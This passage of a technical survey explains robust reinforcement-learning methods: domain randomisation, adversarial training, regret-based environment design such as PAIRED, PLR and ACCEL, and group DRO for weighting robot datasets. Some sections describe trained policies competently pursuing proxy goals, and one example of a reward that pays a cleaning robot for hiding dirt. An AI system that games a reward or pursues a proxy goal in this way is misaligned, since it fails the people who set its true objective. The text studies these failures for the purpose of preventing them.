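|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average settings | 1,710 | 414 |
| α = 1 (domain randomisation) | 3,224 | 1,354 |
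| α = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,196 |
| α = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,833 |
| α = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| α = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 reduced the mean return by 5% but more than doubled the return at the 10th percentile. At α = 0.05, both returns were lower than at 0.1, perhaps because each update then used only 12 runs.

A small α also makes early training unstable. An untrained policy has to find some good runs before it can make them more likely, and EPOpt discards the good runs. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used α = 1 for the first 100 of the 200 updates. The algorithm also differs from its objective, which ranks simulators by their expected return. The algorithm samples only one run from each simulator, so some of the "worst" runs come from easy simulators in which the policy was unlucky.

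### Training against an adversary

EPOpt can only select from the settings that the designer chose to vary. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, or RARL, replaces this list with a second learner that pushes the robot. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, reason that many errors in a simulator act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, resembles a force at the foot that opposes its motion. The objective is

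maximise over π the lowest expected return over all adversaries ν,

where ν chooses a force of limited size in each state. The force limit plays the part of the radius. The adversary may push differently in every state, but it doesn't see the robot's current action before choosing, so the kernels it can produce form an s-rectangular set if nothing else restricts it.

Training alternates between the two players:

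1. Keep the adversary fixed and update the robot's policy to raise its return.
2. Keep the robot's policy fixed and update the adversary to lower that return.
3. Repeat.

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated tasks, training 50 policies per task from different random starts. The adversary pushed the feet of the two-legged Walker2d, for example, and the torso and feet of HalfCheetah. The researchers trained with one torso mass and one friction value, then varied both when testing Hopper and HalfCheetah. RARL had clearly higher returns than ordinary training at most combinations. It also had a higher mean return on the four harder tasks when tested in the unchanged environment without an adversary.

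The force limit is hard to set. A strong enough adversary can stop the robot from ever moving forward, and Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable well before that point.

Alternating updates can also cycle without converging. Suppose the wind blows from the north or the south. A robot gets a return of 10 if it leans into the wind, 0 if it leans the wrong way, and 6 in either wind if it stays upright and walks slowly. Against a north wind, the robot learns to lean north. The adversary then switches to a south wind, the robot learns to lean south, and the adversary switches back. Staying upright has the best worst-case return, but it is not the best response to either wind alone, so a robot that always learns the best response never finds it. If each wind blows in half the runs, leaning in one direction averages 5 and staying upright averages 6, so training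 on both winds together favours staying upright.

Vinitsky and colleagues use a similar wind example to argue for training against several adversaries. Their method, RAP, trains a population of adversaries and draws one at random for each episode. In their tests, the adversaries added disturbances to the robot's commands of up to a quarter of the maximum command. Policies trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other training runs, while policies trained against three did well against both their own adversaries and those from other runs.

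The benefit partly carried over to changes in physics. Over a range of masses and friction values, Hopper's average return was 1,182 with ordinary training, 1,094 with one adversary and 2,039 with three. Domain randomisation reached 2,662, but its policy had been trained on exactly those ranges. On the four-legged Ant, the adversaries made almost no difference. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL did better with a single adversary because Pinto's group had chosen by hand where it could push. When the total amount of training is fixed, adding adversaries leaves less training for each, and Hopper's results on a further set of tests began to decline beyond three adversaries.

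### Generating difficult environments

Friction is a number that a designer can turn up or down, but the shape of a mug is not. Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, proposed DRAGEN for such cases. A generative network learns to summarise each training environment, such as an object to grasp, as a short list of numbers called a latent code, and to turn codes back into environments. The objective is

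minimise over π the highest average cost over all distributions q within Wasserstein distance r of the training distribution.

The distance between two environments is the distance between their codes. Because r limits the average distance, the adversary can change every object a little or a few objects a lot. Training repeats four steps:

1. Train the policy on the current set of environments.
2. Fit the generative network so that the codes also predict the policy's cost.
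3. Move some codes in the direction that raises the predicted cost, with a penalty for the distance moved.
4. Turn the new codes into environments and add them to the set.

Ren and Majumdar tested DRAGEN on swinging up a pendulum using camera images and on grasping three-dimensional objects. In simulation, its policies performed better in unfamiliar environments than the alternatives. On a real robot arm, they grasped objects better than policies trained with domain randomisation.

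The generative network keeps the adversary's environments realistic, but it also limits their range. A network trained only on mugs and bowls is unlikely to generate scissors. A policy may also perform badly in an environment because no policy could succeed there, for example when an object is too wide for the gripper. Selecting environments by regret is meant to avoid such cases.

### What the simulator leaves out

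Some differences between simulation and reality can't be reproduced by changing a simulator's settings. Tobin and colleagues list bending parts, play in the gears, wear and fluid flow as effects that the simulators of the time left out. An adversary's pushes can imitate some of these effects, but they cannot delay sensor readings. Vinitsky and colleagues think their adversaries probably could not reproduce the conditions in any of their tests with altered mass and friction.

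Robust training can help with effects it never included. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a Hopper policy with random friction, damping and inertia but a fixed torso mass. The policy coped with a broad range of other masses, though not as broad as when they also varied the mass in training. Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the real puck, and the arm still succeeded in 91% of attempts. These results don't show how far the protection extends. When Akkaya and colleagues re-ran an older block-turning policy from their own laboratory, it averaged 4.0 successes in a row, down from 18.8, presumably because they had since modified the hand and its surroundings. Chen and colleagues report that, in tests from October 2026 that include domain randomisation and RARL, robust methods do better than standard ones on average but still deteriorate markedly as shifts grow.

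A few runs in the real environment can correct a badly chosen distribution of simulator settings. EPOpt has an optional step that gives more weight to settings that predict the observed runs well. In one test, the true mass and friction were far from the initial guess, and 11 runs were enough to find a good policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning from scratch would have needed more than 20,000. But the "real" environment was the same simulator with other settings, so a perfect match existed. Reweighting cannot add effects that the simulator doesn't model, such as play in the gears.

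### One reaction or a memory

A memoryless policy has to react to a given state the same way on every floor, but a policy with memory can adapt during the run.

Suppose the robot walks carefully for the first tenth of each run, and its small slips reveal the floor. It then continues with Fast on a dry floor and Crawl on a wet one. If returns build up evenly over the run, it gets

dry: 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8
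wet: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.9

With wet floors in a tenth of the runs, it averages 9.3, compared with 9.0 for Fast. Its worst case is 4.9, almost as good as Crawl's 5. The robot no longer has to give up speed on dry floors to be safe on wet ones, except briefly while it finds out which kind of floor it is on. As in the example of the crate and the ramp, memory helps because the friction stays the same throughout a run.

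Peng and colleagues gave their policy a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past states and actions from step to step. On the real arm, this policy succeeded in 89% of attempts, compared with 67% for a policy without memory that had the same randomised training. The 67% figure comes from only 12 attempts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A policy that saw only the last eight states and actions did nearly as well as the recurrent one in simulation (87% against 91%) but reached only 70% on the real arm.

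Akkaya and colleagues looked for direct signs that their policy was inferring properties of its environment. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. Flips slowed again when they erased the policy's memory halfway through a trial. They also trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was close to chance at the start of a trial and later rose above 80%.

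Rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed for a four-legged robot in *RMA*, trains the inference separately:

1. In simulation, train a policy that receives the current state and a short code computed from the true friction, load and other settings.
2. Train a second network to predict that code from recent states and actions alone.
3. On the real robot, where the true settings are unknown, give the policy the second network's prediction.

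The first step is easier than learning to infer the settings and walk at the same time, because the policy is given the settings while it learns how to respond to them. The second step is supervised learning with known answers. The code has to capture only what matters for walking, so two floors that require the same gait can share a code.

Memory doesn't help a policy until it has gathered some evidence about its environment. The Rubik's cube policy was more likely to fail in the first few flips, and a dropped cube ended the attempt. Evidence can also go out of date. When Akkaya and colleagues changed the simulated physics in the middle of a trial, the policy failed more often than when they only erased its memory, probably because it kept acting as if nothing had changed.

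The hardest case is when only a dangerous action reveals the setting. If careful steps feel the same on both floors, the robot can learn which floor it is on only by taking a fast step, which makes it fall if the floor is wet. It then has the same choice as it had without memory, which is to walk fast and accept the falls or walk slowly everywhere.

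## Choosing training environments by regret

A simulator can usually generate far more environments than a policy can train on, and many random ones improve the policy little. In unsupervised environment design, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, a second algorithm, called the teacher, chooses the environments. The designer supplies a simulator with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze or of objects in a warehouse bin, but no distribution over them. Each complete setting of the parameters is called a level. The teacher picks levels for the policy, called the student, to train on, and changes its choices as the student improves.

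Domain randomisation fits this description, with a teacher that ignores the student. Training against an adversary also fits, with a teacher that looks for the lowest return. Dennis and colleagues proposed a teacher that looks for the highest regret. Regret is zero in unsolvable mazes and in mazes the student has mastered, so the teacher favours solvable mazes that the student can't yet solve.

If the teacher and student reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own choice, the student follows a minimax-regret policy. The teacher picks only levels where the student's regret is highest, so the student's average regret on those levels equals its maximum regret. Any other policy would have at least as much average regret on the same levels, so its maximum regret would be at least as high as the student's.

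Dennis and colleagues also prove that a minimax-regret policy succeeds in every solvable level under two conditions. A single policy must be able to succeed in all of those levels, and the returns for success and failure must form two groups, each with a spread smaller than the gap between them. For example, if successes earn 8 to 10 and failures earn 0 to 1, a policy that succeeds in every solvable level has a regret of at most 2. A policy that fails in even one solvable level has a regret of at least 7 there, so minimax regret rules it out however rare that level is.

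### PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL

Regret depends on the best possible return in a level, which is normally unknown. PAIRED (protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design), the method Dennis and colleagues proposed, estimates it with a second student. The protagonist is the policy the designer wants, and the antagonist stands in for the best policy. Each round has four steps:

1. The teacher builds a level.
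2. Both students run in it several times.
3. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The protagonist learns to lower this estimate, while the antagonist and the teacher learn to raise it.

If a maze is unsolvable, both students fail, so the estimated regret is zero and the teacher gets no reward. The estimate is also zero if the maze is solvable but neither student has learned to solve it.

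*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reported another weakness of PAIRED. In a car-racing simulator, its teacher often built simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) improved PAIRED by rewarding the teacher and students for more varied actions and by having the students imitate each other. With these changes, PAIRED performed about as well as methods that replay stored levels.

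The main replay method is prioritised level replay, or PLR. It has no learned teacher, only a random generator and a store of levels with high scores. Jiang and colleagues developed a version called robust PLR, which does one of two things in each round, chosen at random:

1. Generate new levels, run the policy in them without training on the results, and store the levels with high estimated regret.
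2. Replay stored levels, train the policy on them and update their estimates. Levels with high estimates come up more often, as do levels that have not come up for a while.

The original PLR also trained on the new random levels, which robust PLR leaves out. Training on random levels favours a policy with a good average return. Jiang and colleagues prove that if a fraction q of training uses random levels and returns lie between 0 and 1, the policy's maximum regret at equilibrium is at most 2q above the lowest achievable. At q = 0.1 this gap is at most 0.2, but at q = 0.5 the limit is 1, the largest regret possible, so the bound guarantees nothing. In their tests on mazes and racing tracks designed by people, robust PLR did better than the original despite training on less data.

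Robust PLR estimates regret from the student's own runs, so it needs no antagonist. Jiang and colleagues used two estimates, both based on a network that predicts the student's return from each state. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which a run beats the prediction, counting shortfalls as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, subtracts the predicted return from the highest return the student has achieved in that level. Suppose a mouse finds the cheese in one of ten runs through a maze, for a return of 1, and the network predicts 0.1. MaxMC then gives 0.9, which is right if a good policy always finds the cheese. If all ten runs had failed, MaxMC would give about zero, as it would for an unsolvable maze.

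*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which adds an editing step to robust PLR. After training on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random edits to it, such as adding a wall, and stores the edited level if its estimated regret is high. It can therefore produce many similar levels from one rare high-regret level.

Even rough estimates of regret help a great deal when most random levels are unsolvable. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) generated rooms and instructions independently, so a policy might be told to open a red door in a room without doors. Policies trained by domain randomisation solved almost none of the test problems. Robust PLR and ACCEL did far better, and ACCEL usually did best on the problems with the lowest success rates.

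### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A policy that fails after a shift may lack the skill to act well in the new environment, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The mouse that always runs to the top-left corner is an example of goal misgeneralisation, since it navigates unfamiliar mazes well.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call reaching the corner a proxy goal and define two kinds of level. In a non-distinguishing level, such as a maze with the cheese in the corner, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best true return, so only these levels create a training incentive to abandon the proxy.

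Their first theorem generalises the example of the mouse trained for a good average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and training stops when the policy's average return is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training may produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly on every level. If a share β of the levels met in use is distinguishing, that policy loses more than βC in use. With α = ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, it loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 in use.

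The second theorem shows that a policy within ε of the lowest possible maximum regret falls at most ε short of the best true return, whatever the mix of levels. If the policy observes the whole level, as in the mouse's case, its regret is at most ε in every level, so its average regret over any mix is also at most ε.

Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best return on every possible mix has a maximum regret of at most ε. The designer doesn't need to know what the proxy is or which levels are distinguishing, but the guarantee covers only levels that the simulator's parameters can describe.

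### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both predictions in three kinds of maze, each on a 13 × 13 grid with random walls. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the random generator's output, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested each policy on distinguishing levels. The table gives the share at which domain randomisation began to produce policies that pursued the true goal.

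| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish, where the cheese usually is | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

In Keys and Chests, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so a policy that grabs every key does well. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so most keys are useless. Below the thresholds, the policies still did well in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. The failures were therefore mostly due to goal misgeneralisation rather than poor navigation.

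The researchers ran robust PLR and ACCEL with two measures of regret. The first, similar to MaxMC, was the highest return ever achieved in the level minus the policy's current average there. The second replaced the highest achieved return with the best possible return, computed exactly. In the cheese mazes, this takes a shortest-path calculation. In Keys and Chests, it takes comparing 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect keys and open chests, so exact regret soon becomes impractical to compute.

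In most cases, the regret-based methods trained on distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them, and they pursued the true goal even when these levels were too small a share of the generator's output for domain randomisation to succeed. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded at a share of 1%. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. The paper's settings imply that, at that share, the generator produces only about 16 distinguishing levels per run in the cheese mazes, so nearly all the useful training must have come from repeating and editing those few levels.

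With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests. A policy seldom gets a high return by chance when there are only three chests, so the highest return so far understates the highest achievable return. The levels that would have corrected the policy therefore had low estimated regret. ACCEL can fill its store with edited copies of high-scoring levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this flexibility made the biased estimates more harmful to ACCEL than to PLR.

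ACCEL's results also depend on which edits are allowed. In the main tests, edits could change walls and the mouse's starting position, but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the number of keys and chests, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels under either measure of regret, even when the generator produced none. But a designer would have to consider that the cheese might be somewhere else before including such edits.

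Regret-based training took nearly twice as long for the same number of training steps, because it also has to run the policy in levels it doesn't train on. The extra time alone doesn't explain its advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers also trained policies with domain randomisation for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million. When the share was 0.1%, the policies gradually stopped misgeneralising, as we would expect from the first theorem if longer training lowers ε. At smaller shares, they still did worse than policies trained with most regret-based methods did after 200 million steps.

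Another test shows why the first theorem can prove only that misgeneralisation is possible. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, the policy's input contained the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn. When both appeared once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. Such details partly determine which policy training finds among those with nearly the same average return.

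The experiments assume that the simulator can generate distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. Either assumption may fail outside mazes. The second is hard to meet because designers usually check rewards in common situations, while distinguishing levels are rare by definition. If a reward function mistakenly rewards a cleaning robot for pushing dirt under a rug, a teacher that seeks out rooms with rugs will train the robot to do it.

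### Short of equilibrium

The guarantees for PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL assume an equilibrium, but nothing ensures that training reaches one. The student and teacher may keep cycling as each adapts to the other, like the robot and the wind in the example of adversarial training. Training may also stabilize only because the teacher can't find the levels where the student would fail.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their second theorem to imperfect teachers. If the student is within ε of the lowest regret achievable on the teacher's levels, and the teacher is within δ of the highest regret it could cause, the student's loss in use is at most ε + δ. Suppose a mouse has a regret of 0.9 in mazes with the cheese outside the corner, but the teacher has never found such a maze and the levels it chooses have an average regret of 0.05. Then δ is 0.85, so the bound is of little use. Someone reading the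 training records could not tell, because measuring δ requires finding the missing mazes.

Even an exact equilibrium can leave the student badly trained if some regret is unavoidable, as when two T-shaped mazes look identical to the policy. The teacher then keeps choosing those mazes because no others have higher regret, and the student stops learning in ordinary mazes where it could still improve.

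The second theorem becomes weaker in this case. If the policy can't see the whole level, its loss in use can reach ε plus a gap, which is the lowest achievable maximum regret minus the unavoidable regret in the levels it encounters. The T-shaped mazes keep the lowest achievable maximum regret at 1, and ordinary mazes have no unavoidable regret, so the gap for a policy that encounters only ordinary mazes is 1 − 0 = 1. This exceeds the 0.9 reward for success there, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the policy's performance.

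Beukman and colleagues address this problem with a refinement that then minimises regret in the remaining mazes. They call it Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, and if their training algorithm, ReMiDi, converges, the resulting policy meets this criterion. In their experiments, learning stagnated under an ordinary regret-maximising teacher, while policies trained with ReMiDi kept improving.

### Choosing learnable levels

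In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) argue for a different score in tasks that end in either success or failure. Their method, sampling for learnability (SFL), runs the policy repeatedly in many random levels and trains it on those with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for levels that the policy always or never solves.

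In JaxNav, a simulated navigation task, SFL and regret-based methods had similar average success rates over all test levels. But when only the worst fraction of levels was counted, SFL's policies did better for a wide range of fractions. Choosing levels by 1 − p, a near-exact measure of regret, worked as well as SFL when the levels were known to be solvable. This suggests that the other methods did worse because they estimated regret poorly, and that regret itself is a good guide. When unsolvable levels were not excluded, however, 1 − p performed badly because it favoured them.

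Learnability and regret differ most on solvable levels where the policy almost always fails. At p = 0.01, regret is 0.99 and learnability is about 0.01. Scoring these levels so low could be a serious drawback for preventing goal misgeneralisation. A mouse that runs straight to the corner rarely reaches cheese elsewhere, so SFL would give a low score to the mazes that expose the mouse's mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability in this context.

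Learnability can also guide a generator that writes new kinds of levels. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, had a language model write levels as program code for Craftax, a survival game. Their method takes a level that the policy solves at least half the time, favouring those with high learnability, and prompts the model to write a variation suited to the policy's current skills. The resulting policy's mean return was 17% above that of the strongest alternative, and it won some late-game fights that policies trained by earlier methods never won. The researchers had to add a bonus for completing each level's goal. Without it, the policy collected easy rewards instead of pursuing the goal, and its low success rate made the level look too hard when the policy had hardly attempted it.

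### Better estimates of regret

Other researchers have kept regret as the objective and tried to estimate it better. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, add a second term to positive value loss. They train a network to predict the next state and give a level a higher score if these predictions are poor. They reason that a policy's regret comes partly from misjudging where its actions lead. Prediction error is only a rough indicator of regret, since a level can be hard to predict even if the policy already acts as well as possible there.

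TRACED also favours levels that seem to help with other levels. If the scores of the levels replayed in the next round fall, the levels used in the current round get credit. The paper's formula gives every level in a round the same credit, so the credit doesn't show which one helped.

After 10,000 updates on small mazes, TRACED's policies solved 1.22 times as many test mazes as ACCEL's, and training took 6% longer. On much larger mazes of 51 × 51 cells, TRACED's policies solved 27% after 10,000 updates, compared with 20% for ACCEL's after 20,000, but results varied so much between runs that this difference is uncertain. On a simulated two-legged walker crossing rough terrain, TRACED's mean return was 90, compared with 50 for ACCEL after the same number of updates. Removing either part of TRACED reduced performance. The transfer credit mattered more in the mazes and the prediction error mattered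 more for the walker, although the uncertainties overlap.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, criticise positive value loss for counting only the moments when a policy does better than expected, since in a hard level it usually does worse. Their alternative, maximised negative advantage (MNA), is designed to detect opportunities that the policy reached and then wasted. For example, the predicted return might be 0.3 at the start of a maze and rise to 0.8 when the mouse comes near the cheese, but the mouse then wanders off. Ignoring discounting, if the maze is deterministic and the predictions are accurate, a policy that repeated the same first steps could expect a return of 0.8, so the regret at the start is at least 0.5. MNA averages such comparisons over the run.

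Since the predictions may be too optimistic in an unsolvable maze, MNA gives a score of zero to any level that the policy has never solved. Like MaxMC and learnability, it therefore misses levels where regret is high but the policy has never succeeded. If the mouse has never reached cheese outside the corner, all three give mazes with cheese there a score of about zero.

Mead and colleagues also changed how a learned teacher builds levels. PAIRED's teacher completes the whole maze before the student enters and gets one reward at the end, which makes it hard to learn which walls made the maze difficult. Their method, DEGen, generates each part of the maze only when the student first sees it, and rewards the teacher for the regret that follows. In ordinary 13 × 13 mazes, DEGen did about as well as the replay methods. They then added a locked door and a key, which matter in only a small share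 of random mazes because the student can usually walk around the door. DEGen did best in these mazes, followed by Robust PLR with MNA. Robust PLR did very poorly with the older estimates, and SFL also did poorly.

DEGen's advantage grew when the training mazes were 17 × 17 and 21 × 21, because useful mazes became harder to find by random sampling. However, training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL. DEGen also needs a simulator that can compute which parts of a level the student is about to see, which is easy in a grid but much harder for a robot with a camera.

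## Weighting known datasets and user groups by their worst result

Many designers have separate data from a fixed set of sources, such as demonstrations from eleven robot datasets or survey answers from five countries, but no simulator that can generate new environments. The adversary can then choose only how much weight each source gets.

### Raising the weight of the worst group

Let L_g(π) be the average loss of policy π on the data of group g. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, solves

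minimise over π the highest Σ q_g L_g(π) over all weights q,

where the weights can't be negative and sum to 1. The adversary puts all the weight on the worst group, so this is the same as minimising the largest group loss. There is no radius to choose. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of the listed groups, however rare a group is in the data, and nothing else.

An algorithm that always trained on the currently worst group could cycle, like the robot that kept leaning into the latest wind. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found an earlier method of this kind unstable in some settings, so they let the weights move gradually. In each round, the adversary maximises the weighted loss minus 1/η times the KL divergence between the new weights and the old ones. This is the Lagrange problem for KL sets with a price of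 1/η, except that the adversary now wants a high value instead of a low one. The solution therefore has the same form:

new q_g = q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ q_h exp(η L_h), where the sum runs over all groups h.

Suppose a walking robot learns from recordings on a dry floor, a carpet and a wet floor. The weights start at 1/3 each, the losses are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and η = 1. The exponential factors are 1.22, 1.65 and 2.23, which sum to 5.10, so the new weights are 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44. The policy then takes a gradient step on the loss with these weights. If the losses change to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the next weights are 0.20, 0.32 and 0.48. The wet floor still gains weight because its loss, though lower than before, is the highest of the three. In practice η is much smaller, often 0.01, so the weights respond to losses accumulated over many steps.

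If the loss is convex, averaging the policies from T steps gives a policy whose worst-group loss is within order 1/√T of the lowest possible. The loss isn't convex for neural networks, so for them the result is only a guide.

### Networks that memorise the rare group

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on classification tasks where a shortcut works for most examples but fails on one group. Their Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 training photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of them show waterbirds on land. A network that classifies birds by their background is usually right, but gets that group wrong. In CelebA, the task was to recognise hair colour, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task was to judge whether two sentences contradict each other, and words like "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group, in per cent.

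| Dataset | Ordinary training, full fit | Group DRO, full fit | Ordinary training, regularised | Group DRO, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

When the networks fitted almost every training example, group DRO made little or no difference on two of the three datasets, since reweighting has no effect on a perfect fit. The networks had memorised the rare examples without learning anything that applied to new ones. Regularisation, here a strong penalty on large parameters or (for MultiNLI) stopping training early, prevents memorisation. The network then has to fit some groups less well in order to fit others better, and the weights determine which ones it fits better. With fuller tuning of each method, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points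 over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The model still overfits small groups more than large ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy in the smallest group and 1.0 point below in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of each group with n examples. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 photographs and 0.03 for a group of 3,600. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

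A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often. This worked nearly as well as group DRO on the two image datasets, but it did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI because equal sampling doesn't adjust for how hard each group is to fit.

### When the worst group is just noisy

A group's loss may be high because the policy neglects the group or because the group's data are noisy. Raw loss doesn't distinguish the two. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) gives an example with two robot datasets. In dataset A, the demonstrators act so erratically that no policy can get its loss below 0.90, and the current policy's loss is already 0.90. In dataset B, the current loss is 0.60 and a loss of 0.20 is possible. Group DRO puts more and more weight on A, even though only the loss on B can be reduced.

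The usual remedy is to train a reference policy first and replace each group's loss with the excess loss, L_g(π) − L_g(π_ref). If the current policy has a loss of 0.90 on A and 0.60 on B, and the reference has 0.90 and 0.50, the excess losses are 0 and 0.10, so the weight moves to B. Excess loss estimates regret, using the reference in place of the best possible policy.

The estimate is inaccurate if the reference is poorly trained. A dataset that the reference learned badly can seem to need no extra weight even when the policy could still improve on it. For example, once the policy's loss on B reaches 0.50, both excess losses are zero, although the loss on B could still fall to 0.20. Overfitting causes a different error. If the reference has memorised all the data, its loss is near zero everywhere, so the excess loss nearly equals the raw loss.

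### Re-Mix

Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, used excess loss to decide how much of each robot dataset to train on. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection, pools more than 60 datasets from different robots and laboratories. Experts had chosen the proportions for earlier policies by intuition. Re-Mix computes them in four steps:

1. Rescale the actions in each dataset separately to mean 0 and variance 1, and divide each action dimension into bins.
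2. Train a reference policy on the datasets in proportion to their size, and stop before it overfits any of them.
3. Train a second policy by group DRO on the excess loss.
4. Average the weights over that training run, and train the final policy on the resulting mixture.

Step 1 matters because losses depend on units. Hejna and colleagues paired ordinary demonstrations with a dataset of random actions, which no policy can predict. When they only rescaled the ordinary actions to lie between −1 and 1, the random dataset had larger actions and therefore larger losses, and it received 94% of the weight. The rescaling in step 1 reduced its weight to 16%.

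In the main test, they weighted 11 datasets with 350,000 demonstrations in total.

| Dataset | In proportion to size | Chosen by experts | Re-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 42.5% |
| Kuka | 24.9% | 25.1% | 12.1% |
| Bridge | 22.7% | 27.5% | 19.9% |
| Toto | 3.4% | 4.1% | 16.3% |
| Seven others | 8.1% | 16.4% | 9.3% |

Re-Mix halved the weight of the Kuka dataset, which a robot had collected by itself, often with clumsy grasps. It multiplied Toto's weight by almost five, perhaps because Toto's actions have an unusual distribution that is hard to fit. Hejna and colleagues regard this sensitivity to unusual action distributions as a weakness.

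They then tested the policies on two real robot arms, with four tasks and ten attempts at each. All policies were also trained on a few demonstrations from these arms, because none worked at all without them. On average, Re-Mix outperformed the size-based mixture by 38% and the experts' mixture by 32%. Part of the gain may come from a lucky choice of tasks. Re-Mix did especially well at flipping a bowl, which resembles the pouring in Toto, but no better than the others at putting a pen in a cup.

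The weights mattered more when they determined which data to keep. With a quarter of the data, success rates were 82.5% for Re-Mix, 52.5% for the experts' weights and 37.5% for the size-based weights. In these smaller tests, a reference policy trained for 50,000 steps past the stopping point lowered success by more than 15% on average, so the overfitting that Sagawa's group found in classifiers also affects robot data. On the full Bridge dataset, divided into 32 scenes, Re-Mix made no notable difference, probably because the policy could fit every scene well without it.

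A simulated task gives cleaner evidence that the weights reflect demonstration quality. Six people of known skill recorded 300 demonstrations of fitting a nut onto a peg. Without using the skill labels, Re-Mix raised the two best operators' share of the training mixture from 23% to 43%. When trained on half the data, the Re-Mix policy succeeded in 77 of 100 attempts, compared with 53 for the size-based mixture.

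None of these tests measures performance on the worst dataset, and the final policy has no worst-case guarantee because it was trained with fixed weights. Whatever the weights, such training may never select the policy with the best worst case, as in the example of the five specialists that each fail in one environment. Sagawa and colleagues use a similar example to show that fixed weights can't always replace group DRO when losses aren't convex.

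### Cheaper searches and mixed results

Re-Mix has to train two additional full-size policies to find its dataset weights. ProMix finds the weights using a reference policy and a second policy with only 15 million trainable parameters each, then uses those weights to train larger policies. Its search took 11 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 192 for Re-Mix with a 7-billion-parameter policy. ProMix also rewards the adversary for spreading its weights across datasets, so each weight settles in proportion to exp(excess loss/λ). At λ = 0.1, a dataset whose excess loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight.

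Sima and colleagues tested 50-million-parameter policies on real robots, with 9,500 demonstrations from seven kinds of task.

| Mixture | Average success | Worst kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Chosen by experts | 70.3% | 54.6% |
| Re-Mix | 74.8% | 65.4% |
| ProMix | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| ProMix without reference | 72.4% | 54.2% |
| ProMix without spreading | 73.8% | 48.7% |

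The worst task gained 17 points over equal weights, and the average rose too. ProMix's lead over Re-Mix on the average is within the margin of error. Without the reference, most of the worst task's gain disappeared. Without the reward for spreading weight, almost all the weight went to one dataset, and the worst task did worse than with equal weights.

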